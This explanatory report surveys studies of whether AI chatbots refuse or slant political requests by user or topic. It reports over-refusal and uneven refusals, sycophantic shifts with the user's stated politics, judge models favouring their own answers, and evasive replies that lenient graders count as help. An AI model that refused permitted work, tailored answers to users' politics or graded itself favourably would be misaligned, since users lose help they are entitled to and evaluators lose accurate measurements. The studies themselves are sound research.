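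The figures do limit how lopsided the refusals can have been, as the last column shows. At a rate of 1%, GPT-5.5 refused about two of the 200 requests in every 100 pairs. Even if both were right-leaning, it refused only 2% of right-leaning requests and no left-leaning ones, a gap of two points. Gemini refused about 16 of every 200 requests, but only nine of every 100 pairs were uneven. If the judge followed its instructions, it counted every pair with a single refusal as uneven. At most nine of Gemini's refusals were therefore in pairs where the other request was not refused, which limits the gap to nine points. The actual gaps could be much smaller, or could favour the right.

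Refusals also can't explain most of the unevenness in some models. Grok 4.3 treated the two sides differently in 47 of every 100 pairs. It refused 10% of requests, or 20 of the 200 in those 100 pairs, so at most 20 of the uneven pairs can have had a refusal on only one side. In at least 27, Grok must have helped both users but done a noticeably better job for one. By the same reasoning, at least eight of GPT-5.5's ten uneven pairs had no one-sided refusal. A conservative who suspects a chatbot of serving the right less well should probably look at the quality of its answers before counting refusals.

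Grok's scores of 96% for one version and 53% for a later one are not directly comparable. Anthropic ran Grok 4 with its system prompt and used Claude as the judge, and either difference could have changed the score.

Phan and colleagues report separate left and right results for one unusual task. To produce training material, they told four models to pose as secret activists and write neutral-sounding answers with a hidden political spin. They asked each model for one left-wing and one right-wing answer on each of roughly 500 topics. A judge then flagged answers that refused the assignment or spun the topic the opposite way. The judge flagged 1.9% of GPT-5.5's right-wing assignments, or about ten answers, mostly on race and identity, and none of its left-wing ones. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out every assignment, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 each failed on 0.2% of the left-wing ones. GPT-5.5's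 small gap is in the direction critics would expect, but few users ask a chatbot to deceive people in this way.

### Christianity and Islam

Phan and colleagues also designed their own test, which pairs whole subjects instead of opposing positions on one issue. Each of the 50 pairs has one subject they associate with the left and one they associate with the right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, labour unions and the Chamber of Commerce, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. In separate requests, they asked the model to say that each subject is good, bad, right and wrong, and they worded each request five ways. This produced 1,000 pairs of requests (50 × 4 × 5).

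In their most prominent example, GPT-5.5 was asked to criticize Christianity and Islam. It listed ten charges against Christianity, including sexual abuse and its concealment, colonialism, persecution and "moral hypocrisy", then added that some Christians are compassionate. Its answer on Islam began, "I can't help with a blanket attack on Islam or any religion." It then gave a shorter list that blamed particular laws, extremist movements and patriarchal interpretations, and added that nearly two billion Muslims hold widely varying beliefs. It also offered to write a stronger secular critique.

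A Christian could reasonably call this a double standard, because GPT-5.5 cited a rule that covers "any religion" but didn't apply it to Christianity. Khorramrouz and Levy similarly found that older models refused requests to insult Muslims more often than requests to insult Christians. But a single exchange can't show how often GPT-5.5 does this, and the researchers picked this one to illustrate the problem. It's also debatable whether the response counts as a refusal, since it declined the request in its first line and then supplied part of it.

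The scores from the full test are harder to interpret than the example. One judge rates how helpful each response is, from 0 to 2, and Phan and colleagues call the average "Helpfulness Consistency", although it doesn't measure whether a model helps both sides equally. A model that fully helped with every left-coded subject and refused every right-coded one would average 1, and so would a model that gave mediocre help on every subject. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64% and GPT-5.5 scored 76%, so both held back fairly often, but we can't tell from these scores whether either held back more on right-coded subjects.

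Another judge compares the tone and framing of the two responses in each pair, checking for 38 techniques such as selective caveats and loaded words. The commercial models scored poorly on this test, from 25% for Grok 4.3 to 47% for the smaller Grok 4.1 Fast. The judge recorded which side each imbalance favoured, but the scores combine both directions. They are also mainly evidence about slant, since a model can answer both requests but use a different tone for each.

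### Are the pairs equivalent?

Both kinds of pairing depend on someone's judgment that two requests deserve the same response. Islam and Christianity are comparable as religions but poor stand-ins for the American left and right. Many Muslims hold conservative views about sex and the family, and many Christians vote for Democrats. Phan and colleagues say they use the labels only to construct matched comparisons. Even so, a difference in refusals between the two religions doesn't necessarily show that chatbots favor one party.

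Some of the other pairs are more doubtful. The test matches Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. A model might refuse to praise Fuentes because of his remarks about Jews, not because he is on the right. Another pair consists of requests to argue that "systemic racism" is good and that "rugged individualism" is good. People on the left talk about systemic racism because they want to end it, so a request to praise it isn't left-leaning. A refusal would look like bias against the left, even though most people on the left would want the model to refuse.

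Anthropic's pairs avoid this problem by using opposing positions on the same issue, but the evidence may favour one of them. Suppose one user asks what research supports a claim and another asks what research supports its opposite. If the research favours one side, one accurate answer will have stronger evidence than the other, and a judge comparing the strength of the evidence could mark the pair as uneven. A model could then improve its score by padding the weaker case.

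Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true neutrality is impossible because even a moderate view is a political position. A paired-prompt test avoids part of this problem because it compares how a model treats each side and needs no neutral answer as a standard. But choosing which requests to compare is still a political judgment. Testers could at least publish the results for each pair, so that critics could exclude pairs they consider unfair and check whether any difference in refusal rates remains.

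### Arguing against a policy in 16 languages

In one of the most recent studies of refusals, Amayuelas and colleagues went beyond the usual English-only tests and asked 11 models to write for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. They graded 12,318 pairs of responses using Anthropic's method, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and found 14.5% uneven. The models gave more help to the side arguing for the position in 13.4% of pairs and to the side arguing against it in 1.2%.

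The researchers also searched all of the nearly 74,000 responses for refusals, checked each candidate by hand, and confirmed 790. The models refused to argue against a position 554 times (about 2.2% of such requests) and to argue for one 194 times (about 0.8%), a ratio of 2.86 to 1. GPT-5.4-mini, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, and Solar Pro 3 from the South Korean company Upstage together produced 84% of the refusals. Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large never refused.

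"For" and "against" don't correspond to left and right. In American politics, arguing for "environmental policies" usually puts someone on the left, but arguing for "national identity" or "defense operations" more often puts them on the right. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about left and right from the ratio.

Their results by topic come closer to matching the conservative complaint. Between 60% and 75% of pairs were even on gender, immigration and climate change, compared with more than 82% on each of the other 11 topics. Every model did worst on those three. Americans who argue against gender policies, immigration or environmental rules are mostly on the right, so when pairs on these topics were uneven, the conservative side usually got less help. An average over all 14 topics, or over Anthropic's 150, would understate this gap for someone who mainly writes about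 immigration.

The wording may have created part of the gap. The prompts on gender used the term "gender equality" and asked the model to write in opposition to "gender policies". A conservative would be more likely to say that they oppose hiring quotas, and a model may be less likely to comply with a request that looks like an attack on equality itself. Models may also be less helpful in general when asked to argue against something than when asked to argue for it. A researcher could test this by asking for one article supporting stricter border controls and another opposing them. If models were still less helpful to the conservative side when it was arguing for something, a general tendency to avoid negative arguments couldn't be the reason.

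In all 16 languages, the models hedged more when arguing against a position than when arguing for it. The gap averaged 0.43 points on the five-point scale, but it was about 1.6 times that in English and German and smallest in Swahili and Japanese. The researchers also asked for neutral passages. Where these fell between the two sides depended more on the language of the prompt than on the model, with language accounting for about five times as much of the systematic variation. No language leaned the same way on every topic. The researchers used only one translation of each phrase, so some of the variation may come from the translator's choice of words. Even so, an English-only test can't establish how a chatbot treats Americans who use it in Spanish.

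### Right-wing voices in 2024

A clearer left–right gap appeared in older models. Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, tested whether 13 models would help run a fake news campaign about British elections. They wrote 2,200 prompts for false news stories, social media profiles, posts and replies. One template asked for a tweet complaining that a member of Parliament had done something, such as misusing campaign funds, "from the perspective of" a left-wing or right-wing citizen. The political label described the tweet's imaginary author, not the user. The two versions were otherwise identical, so they are better matched than most pairs of political prompts.

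Most of the models seldom refused. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of the prompts in any part of the test. All three were much more likely to refuse when the author was right-wing, whether the prompt asked for false information about how to vote or false claims about MPs.

The same three models refused to write about Labour MPs more often than about Conservative ones. Since most of the claims were damaging, this gave more protection to politicians from Britain's main left-wing party. The models also protected women more than men, but the sample had 20 MPs from each party and equal numbers of men and women, so gender doesn't explain the difference between the parties.

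Both gaps disadvantaged the right, and a critic could fairly cite them as differential refusal, but they don't show its cause. A model might have learned to associate the phrase "right-wing" with extremism or false news without anyone writing a rule about it. All the prompts were for a disinformation campaign, so the fairest remedy might have been to refuse more left-wing requests. The finding is now mainly historical, since Llama 3, released less than a year after Llama 2, refused far less.

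### Criticizing governments

A gap between countries gives some sense of how large differential refusal can be. In the Oversight Board's tests of protest flyers and satirical poems, run in March 2026, models refused more than twice as often when the target country had restrictive speech laws. That average hides big differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
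|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 refused almost a quarter of the requests but treated the two groups of countries alike. Gemini 3 Pro refused fewer overall, but its refusal rates for the two groups differed by 29 percentage points. A chatbot that refuses more political requests may therefore treat different targets more evenly than one that refuses fewer.

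Claude Sonnet 4's gap was 43 points. It wrote a flyer against Donald Trump in all five attempts but never wrote one against Xi Jinping, telling the user that it couldn't criticize Xi "or any other political leader". The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are unreliable. Claude cited a neutral rule but applied it to Xi and not to Trump, much as Alexa declined to promote a candidate only when the candidate was Trump.

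These gaps are far larger than any partisan gap consistent with the paired-prompt results, which is at most nine points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and six for Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison is rough because the tasks and model versions differ. The Oversight Board's results also can't show whether models protect one American party over the other, because Trump was the only American politician named in the prompts.

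### How the judge and the wording change the results

Changing which model grades the responses can shift a score by more than the gap between leading models. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models grade the same 2,419 pairs of responses. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of them even-handed, and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2% even-handed. The researchers examined 12 of the pairs on which the two disagreed and agreed with Gemini's grade on 11. In those 11, the model being tested had written something for both users, but GPT-5.4-mini had counted as help a response that dodged the request, rebutted the arguments it was supposed to make or buried them in disclaimers.

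Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it checked Claude's grading against GPT-5's on 250 prompts. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which a response sounded helpful and neutral but never did the task. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4, so its low score of 66% depends partly on Claude's stricter grading. Lenient grading is a particular problem for testing the conservative complaint, because it misses polite evasions that a frustrated user would call refusals.

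Some judges also favour their own responses. Command A, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, rated its own responses 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did. Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear favouritism. In the test by Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had the best average of six commercial models when it was the judge, but came fourth under each of the three other judges. The top four models had similar scores, so a slight preference for its own style would have been enough to put GPT-5.5 first.

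As judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. This is only partly reassuring, because two models that learned from much of the same text could miss the same political bias and agree on the wrong answer. A stronger check would be to have liberals and conservatives grade the same pairs without knowing which model wrote them.

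The wording of a request can matter even more than the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39% for helpfulness when Phan and colleagues used the form "Tell me how bad X is" and 90% when they used "Argue that X is bad". (Both figures include versions with "good", "right" and "wrong".) Claude seems to treat the blunter wording as a request for its own opinion, which it tends not to give. A tester who used one form for conservative causes and the other for liberal causes would find a large gap caused by the wording rather than by politics. A collection of user complaints could show a similar gap by accident if people on one side tend to phrase their requests more bluntly.

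The same prompt can produce different results depending on how the tester reaches the model. Phan and colleagues first tested Claude Opus 4.7 through the developer interface, which doesn't add Anthropic's system prompt. When they added the instructions on even-handedness from Claude's consumer website, the model's helpfulness fell from 64% to 52%, while its score for balanced tone and framing rose from 39% to 51%. People who use the website may therefore get more hedging and more equal treatment than the original scores indicate.

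## Do chatbots refuse conservative users more than liberal users?

Some chatbots do, but others refuse both groups about equally or refuse conservatives less often. In 2024, an early ChatGPT model mostly refused people who asked for the other side's arguments, whether they were liberal or conservative. In 2026, several models were less likely to give their own opinion on a political question to conservatives than to liberals. Not getting a model's opinion is a smaller loss for the user than being refused help with a task.

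### How a persona test works

A persona test keeps the request fixed and changes what the tester tells the model about the user. The tester might begin one conversation with "I'm a conservative" and another with "I'm a liberal", then ask for the same speech in both. Using the same request avoids an objection that people can raise to a paired-prompt test, that its two requests weren't equivalent.

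The method has a different weakness. The researchers have to decide how a conservative user introduces himself, and the model may react to a detail of the introduction that has nothing to do with politics.

In ordinary use, a chatbot can learn a user's politics from what the user says directly or hints at in earlier messages. It may also remember the user's politics from another conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's memory stores both facts users ask it to remember and details it selects itself. A remark about gun rights in March could therefore affect whether the chatbot refuses a request in June.

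### The match between user and request

In June 2024, Li, Chen and Saphra tested how GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, responded to different user personas, sending it more than 225,000 requests. GPT-3.5 also wrote the personas, as five short self-introductions for each type of user. GPT-4o, a newer model, wrote 30 left-leaning and 30 right-leaning requests about issues that divide Americans in Gallup's polls.

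The requests were deliberately extreme. One asked for a plan to eliminate the Second Amendment, and another for a policy of arming all teachers with no limit on the type of gun. The researchers also kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some personas but not others. The refusal rates are therefore much higher than an ordinary user would have seen, and are not comparable to the 1% to 10% that Phan and colleagues measured in newer models.

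| | Conservative persona | Liberal persona | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning request refused | 44% | 76% | 60% |
| Left-leaning request refused | 68% | 40% | 54% |
| Average | 56% | 58% | |

On average, GPT-3.5 refused right-leaning requests six percentage points more often than left-leaning ones, and it refused liberal personas two points more often than conservative ones. Whether the request matched the persona's politics made a much larger difference. GPT-3.5 refused 72% of the time when they clashed, compared with 42% (the average of 44% and 40%) when they matched.

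Some individual requests produced even larger gaps. GPT-3.5 refused to write the policy on arming teachers in 37 of 50 attempts by liberal personas and none of 50 by conservative personas. It refused to write a policy making climate activism compulsory in schools in 9 of 50 attempts by liberal personas and 49 of 50 by conservative personas.

So a conservative who wanted a conservative argument could improve his chances of getting one by saying he was conservative. Most people probably ask for their own side's arguments more often than the other side's, which changes the average refusal rates a little. If 90% of each group's requests matched their politics, GPT-3.5 would refuse conservatives slightly more often than liberals, 46.4% of the time (0.9 × 44 + 0.1 × 68) versus 43.6%. Refusals would most affect people who needed the other side's arguments, such as a liberal student preparing to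 argue for border controls in a debate.

Li, Chen and Saphra describe this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user's views. Developers can cause it by accident, because the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer ones that agree with them. Sycophancy also affects what models say when they do answer. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) reports that six leading models answered political questionnaires differently when only the stated identity of the person asking changed.

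The researchers in the 2024 study also asked GPT-3.5 for information that OpenAI's policies restricted for reasons unrelated to politics, such as how to make a fake online account look legitimate. Overall refusal rates for these requests did not differ significantly between liberal and conservative personas, so the results don't suggest that GPT-3.5 was generally more likely to refuse conservatives.

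### Politics inferred from age, race and football

GPT-3.5 also changed its refusals for people who never mentioned politics. To measure this, Li, Chen and Saphra listed how often the model refused each request from a given persona, then checked whether that list looked more like a conservative's or a liberal's:

guardrail conservatism = (correlation with conservatives' refusals) − (correlation with liberals' refusals)

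A higher score means that GPT-3.5 treated the persona more like a declared conservative. Scores rose with age, and male personas scored higher than female ones. Of the four racial and ethnic groups, white personas scored highest and black personas lowest. These patterns match how the groups lean in American politics. The scores may also reflect a political difference among Hispanic Americans. Cuban Americans are much more Republican than other Hispanic Americans, and the Cuban-American persona scored −0.05, while the other four Hispanic personas scored between −0.21 and −0.28. But there was only one Cuban-American persona, so this difference could be a coincidence.

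The researchers then tried personas that differed only in which American football team they supported. Teams with more Republican fans tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of 0.42 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure gives about 0.18, so the fans' politics account for roughly 18% of the variation between teams. GPT-3.5 had apparently learned to treat a person's football team as a weak clue to their politics.

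Politics can't explain all of the differences between fans. Los Angeles Chargers fans got 7% more refusals than Philadelphia Eagles fans on right-leaning requests and 10% more on left-leaning ones. A model that assumed Chargers fans were liberal should have refused fewer of their left-leaning requests.

Li, Chen and Saphra tested only GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so their figures are out of date. Their finding that refusals depend on whether a request matches the user's politics is still the clearest published result on the question. If newer models behave the same way, a chatbot could treat a conservative differently even if they never mentioned politics, with no record of the reason.

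### Survey questions in 2026

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues ran a larger test on newer models in *Framing the Narrative* (2026). They wrote 2,700 short biographies, one for each combination of three political labels (liberal, conservative or neutral), ten racial or ethnic groups, three genders, six ages and five levels of education. One might describe a liberal black man in his 40s who had finished secondary school, and another would be identical except that the man was conservative.

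After each biography, the model received a question from a national election survey in the United States, Britain or Australia, such as whether the US should give military aid to Israel. It had to answer on a five-point scale. The 116 usable questions produced up to 313,200 combinations of biography and question for each model.

Three models clearly refused conservatives more often than liberals on the first attempt:

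| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model, refused conservatives about as often as users who stated no political leaning, but it refused liberals less often. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused users more often when they stated any political leaning, by about 14 points for conservatives and 4 for liberals. A critic could fairly object to either model, since the question was the same every time.

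Most of the other models refused too few prompts to show a large gap. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of prompts overall, and its refusal rates for different political groups differed by no more than five percentage points. The remaining open-weight models, which anyone can download, refused less than 1%. Each political label appeared on a third of the biographies, so even if all of those refusals had gone to conservatives, the conservative rate would have been under 3%.

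Whether Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused conservatives more depends on whether giving an overview of the debate instead of a rating counts as a refusal. It openly refused 5.4% of the prompts, with no political gap above five percentage points. But it often gave an overview, even when the researchers resubmitted the prompt up to five times. It ultimately gave no usable rating for 47% of conservative biographies and 37% of liberal ones.

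Questions about abortion drew a disproportionate share of the refusals. Claude Haiku refused 72% of them, but only 4.5% of questions about Gaza and 2.5% of those about Ukraine. Abortion was also the most refused topic for GPT-6 Luna (17%), Llama 4 Scout (23%) and Gemini (30%). Llama 3.1 8B refused questions about Gaza most, at 59%. Both Llama models refused conservatives more than liberals within every topic, so no single topic explains their gaps. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues don't report this breakdown for Claude, so it is unclear how much of its gap came from abortion.

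### A conversation about abortion

In a third experiment, described in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) scripted users who chatted about a political topic and gradually revealed their views on it. The users then asked a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for an answer. He ran 7,500 of these conversations with six models. He counted a reply as a refusal if the model described both sides without taking a position, though many users would call that a balanced answer.

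The six models differed widely on abortion. Google's Gemma 4 refused every user. Grok 4.3 refused most users, with no overall difference by politics. GPT-5.5 refused only 7% of the time, but its refusal rate rose by about 3 percentage points with each step on a five-level scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, or roughly 12 points from one end to the other. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate rose by a similar amount, and Mistral Small 3.2's rose about twice as much.

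Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, refused strongly conservative users less often than everyone else. It took a position in 35% of its answers to them and refused to take one in 97% of its answers to everyone else. Those positions were not always conservative, since it argued for legal abortion with some of these users and against it with others.

Opus 4.8 and Haiku 5.5 are both Anthropic models, but one was more forthcoming with conservatives than with liberals, and the other was less. The tests also differed. Haiku had to give a number right after reading a one-line biography, while Opus was pressed for a definite answer in a conversation of several turns. A general claim that "Claude refuses conservatives" would be wrong for at least one of them.

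The pattern can also change between versions of the same product. When Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, the chatbot, pressed a second time, took a position with 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones, but with hardly any strong conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 took a position at the same point with 62% of moderate conservatives and 32% of strong ones. The change fits Elon Musk's stated politics, but Timoneda points out that nobody outside the company can tell whether it was intentional.

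On climate change, Gemma took no position in nearly half of its answers to people who doubted the science, but it stated the scientific consensus to almost everyone else. Climate sceptics, who in the United States are mostly on the right, therefore met more refusals, although the answer they didn't get was the consensus view they doubted.

### Why the results differ

Li, Chen and Saphra asked for partisan arguments, which can fit or clash with the user's politics. A survey question doesn't take a side, so it can't clash with the user's politics. When a model declines to answer one, it withholds its own opinion, not the user's.

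Chatbots may rarely refuse when given a different task. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) described the user as one of nine American political types, then asked models to comment on short news items about policy. None of the five models with published refusal rates refused more than 0.32% of the time when the prompt gave the user's political type but no stated opinion and did not assign the model a role. The news items covered subjects such as energy, welfare and technology, but not abortion.

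This doesn't explain why models usually refused conservatives more often on survey questions. One possible explanation follows from Timoneda's account, in which a model can answer candidly and risk annoying the user, adjust its answer to suit the user, or decline. If the model's usual answer on an issue is left of centre, a candid answer also suits a liberal user. With a conservative user, the model would have to disagree or change its answer, and it can avoid both by refusing.

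That idea would fit the two Llama models fairly well. It fits Claude Haiku less well, because Haiku also refused liberals more often than neutral users, and it doesn't fit Claude Opus at all. Nobody seems to have tested the idea directly. A researcher could check whether a model refuses conservatives most on the issues where its usual answer is furthest left.

Declining to give an opinion is a weak form of "censorship", even in the loose sense of the word. A user who can't find out what Claude thinks about abortion can still ask it for the arguments, the law or a draft letter to a senator. Many people would also prefer a chatbot to keep its views to itself, as a librarian or doctor might. Claude's reticence is also selective, since Claude Opus 4.8 gave an opinion on pineapple as a pizza topping 99% of the time.

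Even so, the models did treat users unequally. A company can defend a chatbot that tells nobody its view of abortion much more easily than one that tells only some users. If withholding opinions is the neutral policy, neither model was neutral, because Haiku applied it more strictly to conservatives and Opus 4.8 applied it less strictly to strong conservatives.

### Invented users and real ones

All these users were invented, some of them crudely. Li, Chen and Saphra had to discard some of the personas GPT-3.5 wrote, including a set of white personas that echoed the language of fringe political groups. Few people begin a question about healthcare by stating their race, age, education and ideology. Such an opening may change a model's response because it resembles a test or implies that the answer should depend on those traits. Timoneda's scripted conversations are more natural, but every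 user follows the same plan.

The choice of models is another limit. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, the smaller and cheaper models in their families, and switched off the step-by-step reasoning that many chatbots now do before answering. Timoneda used larger models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but his evidence on refusals about American politics comes mainly from one question about abortion and one about climate change. Both studies also reached the companies' models through developer interfaces, without the consumer apps' system prompts or memory.

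Very few researchers have tested memory itself. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers set up two ChatGPT accounts and tried to fill their memories with opposing political views, which was difficult because ChatGPT controls what gets saved. It saved support for gun control to one account on the first attempt. On the Republican account, the researchers expressed support for gun rights in 11 prompts without ChatGPT saving it. After ChatGPT had saved opposition to abortion, it saved support for gun rights on the next attempt. With only one account on each side, the difference could easily be chance.

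Real conversations would be better evidence. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used ChatGPT records donated by users to study what the memory feature stores about them. The same approach could show how often ChatGPT refuses its conservative and liberal users. But real conservatives and liberals ask for different things, a problem that persona tests avoid. Researchers would therefore need to find refused requests in the donated records and resend them with only the user's politics changed.

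## Do the answers chatbots give lean left, and how do users judge them?

Most leading chatbots lean left when asked open questions about disputed American policies, and both Democrats and Republicans notice this. The size of the lean varies by product and issue. The lean is poor evidence about refusals, because it can appear only in the answers a chatbot gives.

### Why critics treat slant and refusal as one complaint

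The Media Research Center publishes its chatbot tests under the name Free Speech America, even when the chatbot answered in full. In October 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025) accused ChatGPT of burying Trump's credit for the peace deal between Israel and Hamas because it listed several other actors first. MRC researchers had also asked it to say in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that autumn's government shutdown. They called the question neutral and the response biased. But the one-word limit left no room for a balanced answer, so ChatGPT could only name a party or refuse to choose.

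Critics have some reason to join the complaint about slanted answers with the one about blocked answers. Users miss the conservative argument whether the chatbot leaves it out or a filter blocks it. An omission may be worse, because it is harder to notice than a refusal. MRC Free Speech America argued in January 2026 that users do not recognize the slant in what AI tells them, and cited interviews in which people generally trusted chatbots but distrusted the news media. Critics also tend to blame both problems on the same people. Fox News reported that media watchdogs had pointed to ties between the Democratic Party and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic.

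Still, left-leaning answers and refusals can occur separately, and reducing one can increase the other. If a company trains its chatbot to stay out of political arguments, the chatbot will give fewer left-leaning answers but will probably refuse more requests, including those from conservatives who want help making their case.

### The *Washington Post*'s test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked six models political questions, requesting 30-word answers. It switched personalization off, which was sensible because Törnberg and Schimmel found that a model's answers can shift with the stated identity of the person asking. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

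The table takes its shares from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* and its model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The last column gives the refusal rates that Phan and colleagues measured separately, when they asked models to help make the case for one side or the other.

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides | Refusals in the separate test |
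|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 7% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 3% (Opus 4.7) |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | 8% |

GPT-5.5 gave the most left-leaning answers and refused the fewest requests. Gemini refused eight times as often but almost always gave both sides. Slant and refusal did not rise together in these models, although they should if the same restriction caused both.

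GPT-5.5 also treated most opposing requests comparably in the separate test, so a conservative who asks it for an argument against single-payer healthcare will usually get a decent one. If he instead asks whether the country should adopt single-payer healthcare, he may get the argument in favour, the side GPT-5.5 took in the *Post*'s test.

GPT-5.5's 3% was a single answer, which fits a set of 30 questions, so some of the differences in the table amount to only a few answers. Grok's 40% and 33% would be 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones, which is too close to establish a lean, while GPT-5.5's 24 left-only answers and 1 right-only answer are far enough apart to establish one.

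Mediaite called Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced". Gemini usually gave both sides in the same answer, while Grok gave only one side in almost three-quarters of its answers, sometimes the left's and sometimes the right's. Grok's average was near the middle, but someone who asked it a single question would probably hear only one side.

The result for Arya is hard to explain if the lean comes from liberal owners or staff. Gab says it built Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles", yet Arya gave about 15 left-only answers and one right-only answer. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or on their output, and the same could be true of Arya. The Decoder also notes that Grok gave only the right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matches Elon Musk's public stance, and infers that someone adjusted it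 on that subject. That is plausible, but one answer is weak evidence of that.

Limiting answers to 30 words may exaggerate slant, because a chatbot might have presented the other side in a longer answer. Gemini still gave some balanced answers within the limit. Another weakness is that the test relied on one reporter's judgment of what counts as left-leaning. The *Post* disclosed a content partnership with OpenAI, but OpenAI's model did worst in the test.

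The companies replied that they aim for neutrality. OpenAI described ChatGPT as objective by default, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat different viewpoints equally. Claude could do that and still score badly on this test, because helping users equally whichever side they ask it to argue doesn't guarantee that it will present both sides when a user asks for neither. The Digital Trends article also cautions that the test did not examine how people vote.

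### What readers from both parties saw

The *Post* built on a 2025 study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers, without knowing which model had written them, and say which way each answer leaned. The participants made 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

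On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven of them. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that the perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. On average, the perceived slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was statistically indistinguishable from neutral, while the models of Musk's xAI had the second-strongest perceived left-leaning slant.

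When asked whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, a model from Alibaba gave an answer supporting abolition because life is always valuable, "even when someone has done something terrible". The answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and participants rated it as left-leaning. They rated a Google model's answer, which gave strong arguments on both sides, as less slanted. An answer can therefore seem slanted without containing a false statement if it leaves out the considerations that matter most to the other side.

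The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and participants found them less biased and trusted them more. Telling a model to be neutral is reasonable when the user asks an open question, but it could produce hedging in a campaign speech.

Hall described a later round, using models released by late summer 2025, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. All the major models except Gemini again seemed noticeably left-leaning, and this time Grok had the strongest slant. Republicans saw more slant than independents and Democrats did, but even Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five models. All three groups rated unslanted answers much higher in quality than answers slanted towards either party. Hall discloses that he advises Meta, one of the companies in this market, on unrelated matters.

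DeepSeek seemed neutral to readers in the first round but gave mostly left-only answers in the *Post*'s test a year later. Both its models and the test method had changed by then, so these two results don't show whether DeepSeek moved left.

### Neutrality as balanced approval

Earlier studies often gave chatbots political quizzes, as Brookings did. But the middle of a quiz's scale is not necessarily neutral, and few people ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead call an answer neutral if people on opposing sides of an issue approve of it equally and as much as possible.

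Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the one on that frontier with the smallest gap between *s*₁ and *s*₂. Both conditions are necessary. If the answer didn't have to be on the frontier, one that everybody hated equally would count as neutral.

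The researchers chose 20 disputes that are largely about values, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each dispute, they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly for or against a policy. Five models answered all 200 questions in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote three special versions of the answers: one for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs.

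They then recruited 7,434 Americans. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues, read one answer on each, and responded to seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted the five possible responses into numbers, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree". These were the average approval scores:

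| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
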